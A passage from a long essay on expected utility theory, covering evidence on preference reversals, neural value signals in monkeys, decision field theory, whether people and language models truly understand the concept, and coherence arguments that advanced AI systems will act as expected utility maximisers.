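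There is little evidence on whether inconsistent preferences harm people. Arkes and colleagues found more than 1,000 articles on preference reversals, in which people rank two options differently depending on how they are asked, but only four tested whether the reversals cost anything. In those four, the reversals largely disappeared once people received financial feedback or others traded against them. This suggests that people correct reversals when they become expensive, roughly as a defender of the axioms would expect. Gigerenzer himself warns against treating a lack of evidence for costs as evidence that there are none.

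The argument from impossibility is better, but it counts against expected utility maximisation more as a procedure than as a standard. For the candidate's tour, Gigerenzer recommends always going to the nearest city not yet visited, and says that heuristics can find "near-optimal" routes. But a route can only be near-optimal by comparison with the shortest route, even if nobody can find the shortest one. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (Krueger, Callaway and colleagues, 2022) likewise holds that perfectly rational choice is almost always out of reach, and that people may rely on frugal heuristics that usually give good results. Camara shows that a limited agent can be objectively better off using heuristics that look irrational to an observer, and proposes in *Tractable Choice* to keep the theory of rational choice and add a theory of what people can do with limited time,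 memory and data.

When an agent fails to maximise expected utility only because the calculation is too large, the failure is one of application, because enough computing power would fix it. "Always take the option with the highest expected utility" is still bad advice for an agent that would have to spend its life finding that option. The agent does better to follow a method that gives good results for the effort, and we can use expected utility to compare such methods.

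This defence is less convincing when nobody can list the possibilities. A chess player knows every legal move, but the person planning the picnic may never have thought of the wasps, and more computing power won't add a possibility that nobody has thought of. Without a list of states, the planner has no sum to approximate, and an observer can't use one to compare heuristics. The observer can still check how well a heuristic worked at past picnics, but must then assume that the next one will be similar.

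## Whether brains contain machinery for expected utility

People rarely calculate expected utilities deliberately, but their brains might do something similar without their noticing, just as they judge distances without doing trigonometry. The LessWrong participant who denied that we have specific machinery for expected utility maximisation was talking about understanding the idea, which is a different ability from carrying it out. Neuroscientists have looked for signs that brains carry it out, mostly in monkeys, by recording from single neurons while the animals choose between rewards. A brain that literally maximised expected utility would have to compute the expected utility of each option and use the results to determine its choice.

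### Neurons that track value

Petracca (2022), in *The utility of goods or actions?*, recounts the early experiments. In 1999 Michael Platt and Paul Glimcher had monkeys choose between drops of juice by moving their eyes. Activity in the lateral intraparietal area, a region involved in eye movements, varied with both the size of the reward and its probability, the two quantities that an expected utility calculation combines. But Dorris and Glimcher found in 2004 that these signals reflected the value of a reward relative to the alternative rather than its absolute value.

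In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of different juices. They inferred from each monkey's choices what amounts of two juices it valued equally. Some neurons tracked the value of one of the juices on offer, others tracked the value of the chosen juice, and a third group signalled which juice the monkey had chosen. The activity didn't depend on where the offers appeared or how the monkey had to move. In 2007 they reported that the signal for one option stayed the same when the other options changed. An animal that compares fixed values of this kind will choose transitively.

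Studies of humans provide some similar evidence. In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* (2023), epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains reported how much they valued snacks. Activity at many sites, including the orbitofrontal cortex, rose with the value they reported. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) describes an imaging study in which activity in one frontal region tracked the rate at which people traded money for views of attractive faces. However, the paper questions whether there is a common scale of value.

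### Dopamine and a measured utility curve

Dopamine neurons typically fire more when a reward is better than predicted and less when it is worse. A fully predicted reward produces no response. In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014) asked whether the response to a larger-than-predicted juice reward depends on the extra juice or on the extra utility.

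Stauffer and colleagues first measured the utility functions of two monkeys from their choices. On one day, a monkey found a 50-50 gamble between 0.1 and 1.2 millilitres of juice as good as a certain 0.76 millilitres. If the two prizes have utilities of 0 and 1, then 0.76 millilitres has a utility of 0.5. They then used 0.76 millilitres as a prize in two new gambles to find the amounts with utilities of 0.25 and 0.75, and continued in this way. Both monkeys' curves steepened at small amounts and flattened at large ones, so the monkeys sought risk when little juice was at stake and avoided it when more was. The curves predicted the certainty equivalents of 12 new gambles better than expected value did.

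The researchers then recorded from 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys received the results of three gambles, each with even odds: 0.1 or 0.4 millilitres, 0.5 or 0.8, and 0.9 or 1.2. The better result was always 0.15 millilitres above the gamble's average, so neurons that tracked only the amount of juice should have responded equally to all three. Instead, the response to 0.8 was about twice as large as the responses to 0.4 and 1.2. The utility curve is steepest around the middle gamble, so an extra 0.15 millilitres adds the most utility there.

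Stauffer and colleagues also compared two gambles with the same average, 0.65 millilitres. The monkeys valued a gamble between 0.1 and 1.2 millilitres more than one between 0.5 and 0.8, and their dopamine neurons responded more strongly to the picture that signalled it.

This is good evidence that something in the brain corresponds to the curvature of the utility function, which economists had only inferred from choices. It is weaker evidence that the signal causes the choices, because most of the recordings come from times when the monkeys had nothing to choose. When a reward was worse than expected, the responses of the neurons as a whole also had no reliable relation to utility, perhaps because a neuron that already fires slowly can't slow down much. Since every gamble in the recordings had even odds, the experiment doesn't show whether the neurons weight other probabilities as expected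 utility theory requires.

### Monkeys and the axioms

Schultz's group has also tested whether monkeys satisfy the axioms. In *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* (2021), Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues describe this testing as the first step in a longer plan. If the animals satisfy the axioms, researchers can infer a utility function from their choices and then look for neurons that track it.

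They began with transitivity, using repeated choices between three amounts of juice. In all 141 sets of three, monkeys that usually chose A over B and B over C also usually chose A over C. To test continuity, they offered four monkeys a choice between a middle reward and a gamble between a better and a worse one, and varied the odds in steps of 10 percentage points. All four monkeys switched to the gamble once its odds were good enough. An animal that always took the option with the largest possible prize, whatever its probability, would have violated the axiom. This shows that the monkeys traded amount against probability, but it is an easy test of continuity, because the usual counterexamples involve outcomes such as death and the worst outcome here was little or no juice.

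Satisfying independence was harder for them. In *Risky choice*, Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022) gave each of three monkeys 18 problems of Allais's type and 18 common ratio problems, with prizes of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 millilitres. The monkeys reversed their majority choice in only 9 of the 108 tests, and 8 of these reversals came from one animal. Eight of the nine also went in the opposite direction to Allais's choices: the monkey preferred the riskier option when the alternative was certain, and the safer option when neither was certain.

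Smaller shifts were more common. In 22 of the 54 Allais-type tests, the riskier option's share of choices changed reliably between the two pairs, and in 17 of these it fell. Simple random error can't explain these shifts, because the difference in expected utility is the same in both pairs. In the common ratio problems the difference shrinks, so similar shifts there are not clear violations of expected utility.

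Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues then compared three models of the choices, using a score that penalises extra parameters and is lower for a better fit.

| Monkey | Expected value | Expected utility | Prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 204.4 | 149.5 | 140.5 |
| B | 144.8 | 118.7 | 114.4 |
| C | 216.8 | 115.6 | 110.4 |

Prospect theory fitted best for all three animals, but most of the improvement over expected value came from the utility function, which expected utility theory also has. Expected utility theory therefore approximates these monkeys' choices fairly well but does not describe them exactly. Their probability weights also differed from the usual human ones. In the curve fitted to monkey B, a 10% chance has a weight of about 3% and a 90% chance about 94%, whereas people typically give small chances too much weight. The animals had practised for months with real rewards, which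 may explain why they reversed their choices less often than people do.

### Choosing without stored values

Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that the brain can compute values but doesn't usually do so to make choices. They use "value" to mean a single number for an item's worth, on a scale that applies to every kind of item.

Their alternative is that animals learn a policy, a set of tendencies to act one way or another. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner can strengthen actions that turn out better than expected and weaken those that turn out worse, until it always takes the third action. The strengths of its tendencies might then be 0, 0, 1 and 0. It chooses as well as possible, but nothing in these numbers shows that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the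 first. (Some learners of this type also keep an estimate of how good their overall situation is, but not of each action.)

Hayden and Niv cite a 2015 experiment by Palminteri and colleagues as evidence that people learn in this way. Participants learned which of two options was more likely to bring a reward, and which of two others was less likely to bring a punishment. They later tended to choose the better of the punishing options over the worse of the rewarding ones. If they had been comparing stored values, they would have favoured the option that sometimes brought a reward. Their preference is what we would expect if they had learned a tendency to choose the better option in each original pair.

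They also question what the recordings show. A valuable reward attracts more attention and prompts more vigorous movement, so neurons involved in either will seem to track value. Some orbitofrontal neurons fire more as value rises, some fire less, and most show no relation to it. If an experiment uses only a few juices, neurons that merely identify the juice could produce this mixture by chance. In a 1999 study by Tremblay and Schultz, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse, so their responses look more like a signal of preference than of value.

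Several experiments, some of them earlier than Hayden and Niv's paper, bear on these objections. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) reports that neurons tracking offers in monkeys adjust to the range of values available, so a given difference in value changes their firing less when the range is wide. The monkeys' preferences didn't change with the range, so some later stage must correct for the adjustment. A signal that depends on context can therefore still support stable choices. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, found that monkeys' neural responses to a reward fell as the animals became sated with it, which should not have happened if the neurons only identified the reward.

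Other researchers have interfered with the neurons directly. According to *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (2022), electrical stimulation has shown a causal link between offer values in the orbitofrontal cortex and choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022) reports that weak stimulation in monkeys disrupted the comparison of offers without altering their values. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) switched off part of the orbitofrontal cortex in mice, which made their choices between juices erratic. But Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022) conclude that value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex of rats drive learning, not choice, and *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports that switching off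 the medial part of the region left choices unchanged. Differences between species, tasks and parts of the orbitofrontal cortex may explain some of the conflict.

Even the successful interventions don't settle the dispute with Hayden and Niv, since interfering with a learned tendency would also change choices. Hayden and Niv propose a more direct test. An experimenter would show a monkey two pictures it had never seen together, each promising 0.1 millilitres of juice, and compare the neural response with the response to a single picture promising 0.2 millilitres. If neurons represent value on a common scale, the responses should match. They knew of nobody who had done this.

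### Decision field theory

A brain could also represent the utilities of outcomes without computing an option's expected utility. Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend proposed such a theory, called decision field theory, in 1993. The LessWrong post *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* explains it by starting from expected utility and adding one complication at a time.

Suppose exactly one of two events will happen. Option A gains 200 units of utility in the first event and loses 200 in the second, while option B loses 500 in the first and gains 500 in the second. If the first event has a probability of 60%, the expected utilities are 40 for A and −100 for B, so an expected utility maximiser always takes A.

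In decision field theory, the person thinks of one event at a time. Thinking of the first event favours A by 700 units, and thinking of the second favours B by 700. Attention moves back and forth, and the person adds up these differences until one option is far enough ahead. If each thought has a 60% chance of being about the first event, independently of the others, the results depend on how large a lead the person requires:

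| Lead required, in thoughts | Chance of choosing A | Average number of thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 3 | 77% | 8 |
| 5 | 88% | 19 |
| 10 | 98% | 48 |

Someone in a hurry settles for a small lead and often chooses B, while someone making an important decision waits for a large lead and nearly always chooses A. Even the more careful person doesn't multiply utilities by probabilities, and the probabilities affect the choice only through how often each event comes to mind.

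The person may also favour one option from the start, perhaps from habit. If B starts two thoughts ahead, the chance of choosing A is 37% when the required lead is three, but 96% when it is ten. Busemeyer and Townsend also allow early and late thoughts to count differently, and let consequences attract more attention as the person gets closer to committing. Attention tends to rise more steeply for losses than for gains, so someone who favours a risky option early on may back out at the last moment. In the final version, each thought takes so little time that preference changes almost continuously.

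The choices match expected utility exactly if attention doesn't fluctuate and each event gets weight in proportion to its probability. They match it nearly always if attention fluctuates around the right proportions and the person takes long enough. But suppose the second event is so vivid that it takes up 55% of the person's thoughts, although its probability is 40%. The person then chooses A 45% of the time if the required lead is one, but 12% of the time if it is ten. More deliberation then makes the person depart from expected utility more consistently. Hurried errors are failures of application, and so is misdirected attention if the person would correct it after noticing it.

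The post concludes that utility functions are a poor model of human beings. A commenter replied that very simple utility models already predict how buyers respond to prices, and doubted that decision field theory predicts enough outside the laboratory to justify its complexity. Both can be right, since an economist can forecast demand without knowing how long each buyer hesitates.

### Whether the brain is relevant

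Gul and Pesendorfer would regard most of this research as irrelevant, because they count only choices as evidence for an economic theory. On their view, expected utility theory makes predictions about choices and no assumptions about the brain, so no brain recording can contradict it. The theory would still be correct for a person whose choices satisfied every axiom, even if none of that person's neurons tracked utility.

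This argument succeeds for the as-if reading but not for a theory about what causes choices. If utilities are real states that produce behaviour, changing those states in the brain should change a person's choices. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, point out that behaviour alone can't verify that people choose by computing and comparing values. Knowing the process can also help to predict choices. For example, expected utility theory and decision field theory can make the same predictions about unhurried decisions but different ones about hurried decisions. Gul and Pesendorfer could answer that hurried decisions are choices too, so behavioural evidence still decides between the theories. That seems correct, but an economist who ignores the process may never think to test hurried decisions.

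A neural signal that follows a utility curve doesn't favour expected utility theory over prospect theory, because both theories use such a curve. They differ in how they weight probability. Under expected utility theory, the signal for a gamble should rise as much when the chance of winning goes from 10% to 11% as when it goes from 99% to 100%. A larger rise in the second case would fit prospect theory better. Since the monkeys' choices already suggest uneven weights, a signal that drives those choices is unlikely to be exactly proportional to probability.

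The claim that we have no specific machinery for expected utility maximisation is partly right. Monkeys, and probably people, have neurons whose activity varies with the value of rewards, and some of these neurons also respond to risk or probability. But researchers have not found a circuit that performs the whole calculation as the theory defines it, and the same signals could be used for learning, attention or a different rule of choice.

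Even if the brain had a circuit that computed expected utility, that would not show that anyone ought to maximise it. People could still ask whether it was reasonable to ignore how the risks are spread, even if their own brains followed the formula perfectly. They could also decide to follow the formula with pencil and paper without having such a circuit.

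## Whether knowing the words amounts to understanding the concept

The LessWrong participant who said that we have no specific machinery for expected utility maximisation also doubted that we really understand it. If that is right, many violations of the theory are weak evidence about it, because people who do not understand a rule are not rejecting it when they break it.

### The argument from machinery

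The participant didn't set out the argument in steps, but a fair reconstruction has five:

1. Human brains have no machinery specifically for expected utility maximisation, as they do for orders and flat prohibitions.
2. We can therefore grasp it only by combining general processes that exist for other purposes.
3. These processes produce the words "expected utility maximisation" and a short gloss, "act to get the most of what you really want".
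4. Someone whose grasp of a concept consists of its name and a short gloss understands it only thinly.
5. So our understanding of expected utility maximisation is thin.

By "machinery" the participant meant only that evolution gives us reason to expect nearly everyone to understand commands, not that a particular region of the brain is responsible. As evidence, the participant cited the success of appeals to authority and Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people gave what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. But this shows that people readily obey orders, as a trained dog does, not that they understand them especially well.

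The fourth premise is plausible, because the gloss leaves out probability. Someone who knew only the gloss, and wanted a million dollars more than anything else on offer, might take a 1% chance of a million over a guaranteed $900,000. By expected utility, the gamble is the better choice only if the million has more than 100 times the utility of the $900,000, where getting nothing has zero utility.

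The third premise is the weak one. General processes produce the words and the gloss, but that doesn't mean they produce nothing else. They also let people work through the umbrella example, and let von Neumann and Morgenstern prove their theorem.

The participant compared our understanding to a Turing tarpit, a programmers' term for a system in which everything is possible but nothing is easy. In a language with only a few primitive commands, a programmer can in principle write any program, but may need pages of code to multiply two numbers. The participant therefore conceded that what we have is "still an understanding". The comparison supports this concession better than it supports the conclusion. The multiplication program is long and slow, but once it works, it multiplies as accurately as any other. Similarly, a person may fully understand expected utility maximisation even if it is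 hard to learn and slow to use.

Another participant asked whether we understand the idea through the highly general machinery of the cortex. The first participant agreed, but added that we understand it in very abstract terms. The same is true of most abstract concepts, including those in arithmetic. People have been writing for only about 5,000 years, which is too short a time to evolve circuits for long multiplication, so someone working out 347 × 28 = 9,716 on paper must use memory, vision and language. Yet many people understand multiplication well. They can see that 97,160 must be wrong, because even 350 × 30 is only 10,500, and they can explain why each line of the working starts one place further to the left.

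People understand multiplication even though they rely on general cognitive abilities to do it, so relying on such abilities doesn't make an understanding shallow. Someone could object that arithmetic builds on an inborn sense of quantity. But expected utility may build on something just as basic, since even monkeys trade off the size of a reward against its probability.

### Having a concept and believing it

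The argument treats three separate questions as one: how a brain implements a concept, whether a person has the concept, and whether the concept is true or binding. A historian can understand phlogiston, the substance that 18th-century chemists thought burning materials gave off, and know that it doesn't exist. Allais understood expected utility theory very well but rejected it as a standard for rational choice.

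In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for matching symbols. His answers seem fluent, but Searle held that he understands none of them. If so, producing the right words is not enough for understanding. But the man's problem is that he can't connect the symbol for rain with rain, not that he uses general-purpose machinery. Someone who has learned about expected utility, by contrast, can use it to decide whether to take an umbrella.

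Another doubt is that no finite set of correct answers proves that someone has grasped a rule. Suppose a student has only ever worked with probabilities of 1% or more. Her answers fit expected utility maximisation, but they also fit a rule that treats all smaller probabilities as zero. Saul Kripke raised the same doubt about addition in 1982, so it gives no special reason to think that people fail to understand expected utility.

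In practice, we look for abilities beyond repeating a definition. We could ask a student who learned the theory from coin tosses to apply it to a new kind of case, such as choosing between a non-refundable train ticket for 40 dollars and a refundable one for 60 when she has a 30% chance of having to cancel. If she is risk-neutral over such sums, she should buy the non-refundable ticket, because the refundable one costs her 42 dollars on average. If the chance of cancelling rises to 40%, the refundable ticket costs 36 dollars on average and becomes the better choice.

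We could also see whether she notices the agent's mistake of averaging the dollars before taking the square root. And we could ask her to explain why doubling every utility never changes the best choice, while taking the square root of every utility can.

These tests resemble the marks of understanding that philosophers have proposed. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes several of these proposals. Some emphasise knowing what would happen if things were different, or coping with unfamiliar cases. Others emphasise seeing how facts are connected, or finding one rule behind many cases.

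The tests don't require the student to maximise expected utility in her own life. So the participant's claim that nobody they know acts like an expected utility maximiser is weak evidence that nobody understands the concept. People often break rules they have accepted, as Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects did.

### Understanding and training

If people depart from a standard because they don't understand it, those who understand it better should follow it more closely. In *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making*, Stanovich and West (1999) call this the understanding/acceptance principle and trace it to Slovic and Tversky's work on Allais's problem. They tested it by comparing people who differed in reflectiveness and ability, and by giving people arguments about the problems they had answered.

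In one problem, a disease affects one person in 1,000. A test always detects it, but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely are they to have the disease? Of 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive, as do about 50 healthy people, so the standard answer is about 2%.

People who answered above 90% scored higher on tests of cognitive ability than people who answered below 10%, the opposite of what we would expect if the low answers came from better understanding. People who gave low answers were also less likely to use statistical evidence in other problems, so some of them had probably reached roughly the right answer for the wrong reason. Reading an explanation of the standard answer did little to move people towards it.

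On many other reasoning tasks, more able students did come closer to the standard answers. In earlier experiments by the same researchers, scores on a university entrance test correlated at 0.35 to 0.47 with performance on tasks such as judging whether a syllogism is valid. This fits the principle, although good students may also have learned which answers their teachers expect. Hardman (2001), in *The understanding/acceptance principle*, objects that there is little evidence that the principle can help decide between rival standards. His subtitle, "I understand it, but don't accept it", describes a position that no test of understanding can rule out.

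Training provides more direct evidence, because a researcher can decide who receives it. In *Teaching the Use of Cost-Benefit Reasoning in Everyday Life*, Larrick, Morgan and Nisbett (1990) studied training in the cost-benefit rules of microeconomics, such as ignoring money that has already been spent and can't be recovered. Both extensive formal training and brief training given to randomly chosen beginners affected people's reasoning and the behaviour they reported. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) similarly found that teaching people abstract statistical rules changed how they reasoned about many subjects. In a typical problem, someone buying a car has to weigh a large survey of owners against one friend's heartfelt testimony.

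A lesson on an abstract rule can therefore teach people more than the rule's name and definition, since they go on to use the rule in cases the lesson didn't cover. The evidence about behaviour is weaker, because participants in the cost-benefit study reported their own behaviour, and people who choose to study economics may have reasoned differently from the start.

Extensive training doesn't remove Allais's pattern. In *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025) gave his problem to 259 certified public accountants and 648 students. Accountants work with numbers every day and their education includes expected utility theory, yet they showed the pattern, and their choices resembled the students'. People in both groups who did well on a test of cognitive reflection showed it too. The accountants' answers also depended on whether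 the same results were described as gains or losses, and this effect was no smaller for business problems than for medical ones.

Reyna and colleagues think that even experts rely mainly on the gist of a choice. In Allais's first choice, one option guarantees some money and the other might pay nothing, so people take the guarantee. In the second choice, both options might pay nothing and the chances of 10% and 11% seem about the same, so people choose the larger prize. If so, the accountants can do the sums but don't base their choices on them. We can't tell from their choices alone whether they failed to notice that the theory applied or disagreed with it.

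### Competence and lapses

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that mistakes in reasoning experiments don't show that people reason by bad principles. He borrowed a distinction from linguistics between competence, the rules a person has mastered, and performance, what the person does on a given occasion. A tired speaker may garble a sentence without having forgotten the grammar. Likewise, someone may understand expected utility maximisation and still multiply by the wrong probability when distracted.

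Stanovich and West found correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 between people's performance on several quite different reasoning tasks, so people who did badly on one task were more likely to do badly on another. Momentary lapses alone wouldn't produce this pattern, so at least some errors must have a lasting cause, such as limited memory or a misunderstanding. These errors would still be failures of application.

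Other critics, including the psychologists Lance Rips and Philip Johnson-Laird, complained that a determined defender can explain away any error as a lapse or a misreading of the question. *Reason and Rationality*, a survey of the debate, also describes the other side's objections that deriving standards from logic and probability theory is harder than it seems, as is telling when someone has violated them.

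Cohen went further and held that the standards themselves come from ordinary people's intuitions, so the correct principles of reasoning would be whatever principles make up human competence. This view faces the objection, from the LessWrong discussion, that it makes a mind rational by definition. If most people's settled intuitions favoured Allais's choices, Cohen's view would seem to make those choices correct, and no argument for independence could show otherwise. The distinction between competence and performance is useful without this claim, because someone can master a rule and follow it perfectly even if the rule is bad.

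### Language models that define a concept and misapply it

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of text, so they are an obvious place to look for words without understanding. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) begin *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* by asking why a short exam can test a person's understanding. They answer that people misunderstand concepts in only a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the poems wrong. This is also a practical answer to Kripke's doubt, since a few questions are enough if nobody holds the stranger rules that would fit the same answers.

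A language model might misunderstand in ways that no person does. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of Russian legend, for when a model answers questions that only someone with the correct concept could be expected to get right, but then misapplies the concept. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme.

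They tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, including strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, produce examples that met certain conditions, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. In a separate test, each model produced an example or a counterexample and later judged whether it fitted the concept. The published scores for classification and self-judgement are doubled, so that guessing scores 1. The approximate raw percentages are:

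| Model | Classified wrongly | Generated wrongly | Edited wrongly | Contradicted its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| All models tested | 28% | 40% | 40% | 11% |

The first three columns count only concepts that the model had defined correctly. The last column's average also includes two small OpenAI models that weren't in the main test. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models have conflicting ideas of the same concept. That conclusion fits GPT-4o better than DeepSeek-R1, which made as many errors but almost never contradicted itself.

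The results show that a correct definition is poor evidence that these models can use a concept. They show less clearly that the models' errors are unlike human ones. Mancoridis and colleagues support this claim with examples of mistakes they think no person who understood the concept would make, rather than with scores from a human comparison group. Some tasks also involve judgement. The psychology examples came from a Reddit forum, and a competent person might disagree with the experts about whether a comment shows a particular bias.

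They also ran an automatic test in which a model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded its own answers. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time, which they call a lower bound on misunderstanding because a model may also approve its own wrong answers. But this assumes that every disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept. The test also counts arithmetic slips and failures to write a wrong answer when asked for one, so Cohen's distinction is as useful here as it is for people.

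All these models are now old. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a related test in which GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but 13% when it was an unlikely one. Newer models that reason at length before answering do much better on such tasks, but their accuracy still depends on how likely the answer is as text. The survey concludes that the models' understanding is real but uneven.

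A language model's understanding might be uneven, and Queloz and Beckmann give a reason why. In people, the abilities to explain, predict and diagnose usually go together, so failing at one counts against the others. Queloz and Beckmann compare a language model to a jury whose members change every morning and leave notes for their successors. Some notes are expert and others are superficial, but the jury must deliver one verdict. Similarly, many mechanisms of varying quality contribute to each of a model's outputs. Poor mechanisms may outweigh a sound one, so a model can answer wrongly despite having a good procedure, or correctly without using one.

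Several experiments have found a similar gap between knowing and doing when models make decisions. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on a task where they pressed buttons whose average rewards they didn't know. To do well, a player has to try unfamiliar buttons before settling on one. The models reasoned correctly about what to do 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases they chose the button that had given the best rewards so far. Further training on the rewards narrowed the gap.

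An agent can score poorly because it didn't know what to do, or because it knew and didn't do it. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) distinguishes these cases by comparing each agent with an ideal statistical reasoner that has only the agent's information, and by examining the reasons the agent gives.

*Represented but Not Used* (2026) has the most relevant result for the argument from machinery. Researchers could read the expected future return of an action from the internal activity of language model agents, even when the agents chose a worse action. Changing the activity along the direction that carried this information had little effect on their choices, though changing it along a related direction had more. These agents had an internal signal close to an expected value but didn't reliably use it, so specific machinery for a quantity doesn't guarantee that an agent will act on it.

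A model can also have knowledge that its answers don't show. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares the grammatical knowledge reflected in the probabilities models assign to sentences with their answers to direct questions about grammar. In the languages with the most training text, a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters scored 47 percentage points higher when tested through probabilities, and one with 27 billion scored 7 points higher. Many native speakers likewise follow grammatical rules they couldn't state, and a person could weigh risks sensibly without having heard of expected utility.

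### What a thin understanding would explain

Suppose the participant were right that nobody understands more of expected utility maximisation than the phrase and its short definition. People would then constantly misapply the theory, and their choices would not be evidence that they had considered and rejected it. The theory would also be useless as advice until someone found a way to teach it. But this would not settle whether its axioms are reasonable, which depends on the arguments for them rather than on how many people can follow those arguments.

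A shallow understanding of the concept also wouldn't support the participant's claim that the concept itself is never at fault, because people can have a shallow understanding of bad theories as well as good ones. Most people in the 18th century could not have explained phlogiston, and better teaching would not have made the theory correct.

Poor understanding can't explain every violation either. Among the participants in Eli's experiment who understood independence, the largest group still made Allais's choices, and they had presumably used the same general mental abilities as everyone else to understand it.

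## Whether advanced AI must maximise expected utility

People break the axioms through haste, confusion or disagreement. Some AI safety researchers have argued that very capable AI systems won't, because breaking them leads to needless losses, which a capable system avoids. Omohundro (2008) gave an early version of this argument, claiming that AI systems able to improve themselves will tend to express their goals as utility functions and act roughly like the rational agents of economic theory. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the text of his talk, describes a machine that plays both chess and checkers. To decide which game to play, the machine needs a way to weigh one against the other, and a utility function provides it.

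The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). One of his examples is a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If the administrator pays $1 million for a transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, he could have saved two more lives for $900,000 less. To avoid such waste, he must choose as though each life had the same price, though he need not think of lives as having a price. For instance, he might accept every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and reject every option that costs more (leaving aside options too large for the remaining budget).

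Bales and Thornley, both philosophers, have each stated the general argument in explicit steps. A version that combines theirs is:

1. If an agent violates any of the four axioms, someone can offer it a series of trades that it will accept and that leave it with a sure loss.
2. Highly capable AI systems won't be open to this kind of exploitation.
3. An agent that satisfies the axioms acts as if maximising expected utility.
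4. Highly capable AI systems will therefore act as if maximising expected utility.
5. Knowing this helps us predict what they will do.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved the third claim, and the fourth follows from the first three. Critics still dispute the other three.

### Whether every violation leads to a sure loss

Bales points out that the first step lacks support for continuity, because nobody has found more than an "almost" money pump for that axiom. A capable AI might even violate continuity by design. If a system built to promote wellbeing treats suffering as worse in proportion to the number of people who suffer, it may regard the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad and accept losses to avoid any chance of it. This wouldn't make it easy to cheat. If a stranger promised it an infinite benefit for £100, the system would have to consider whether the stranger was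 lying and whether spending the £100 elsewhere would do more for the same goal.

Completeness is more controversial. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley argues that none of the usually cited theorems proves the first step. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, connects the axioms with expected utility but not with losses. Yudkowsky relies instead on Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which shows, roughly, that any rule for acting on observations either fits some set of prior probabilities or does worse than a rule that fits one.

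Suppose option A has a utility of 10 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, option B has the reverse, and option C has 4 either way. No probability of rain makes C the best choice, and tossing a coin to choose between A and B is better than C in any weather, because it gives an average of 5. An agent that avoids C is therefore acting as if it had some probability for rain. But the example, like Wald's theorem, starts with numerical utilities and averages them over the two sides of the coin, so it can't show why an agent must have such utilities or average them. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes its demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not as proofs.

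An AI could have incomplete preferences and protect itself with Leila's rule of never choosing an option after refusing something it prefers. Defenders of the argument reply that such an AI would do better to make a commitment in advance that completes its preferences. For example, suppose an AI serves two users and refuses any change that makes either of them worse off. It will soon receive one of two equally likely offers. One gives the first user 10 units of utility and takes 1 from the second, and the other does the reverse. The AI would refuse both. But if it commits now to accepting whichever offer comes, each user gains 4.5 units on average, so the commitment is an improvement by the AI's own standards. It would then behave like an agent with complete preferences, trading one user's interests against the other's.

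Critics answer that this problem comes from considering offers one at a time and giving each user a veto. An AI that chose a good plan at the start and stuck to it would accept the offers too, even if it had no view about which user matters more. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds if we only want to model how an AI behaves, but says Thornley is asking whether the AI will really decide by maximising expected utility. If so, their disagreement is partly the old one between the as-if and mental-state readings.

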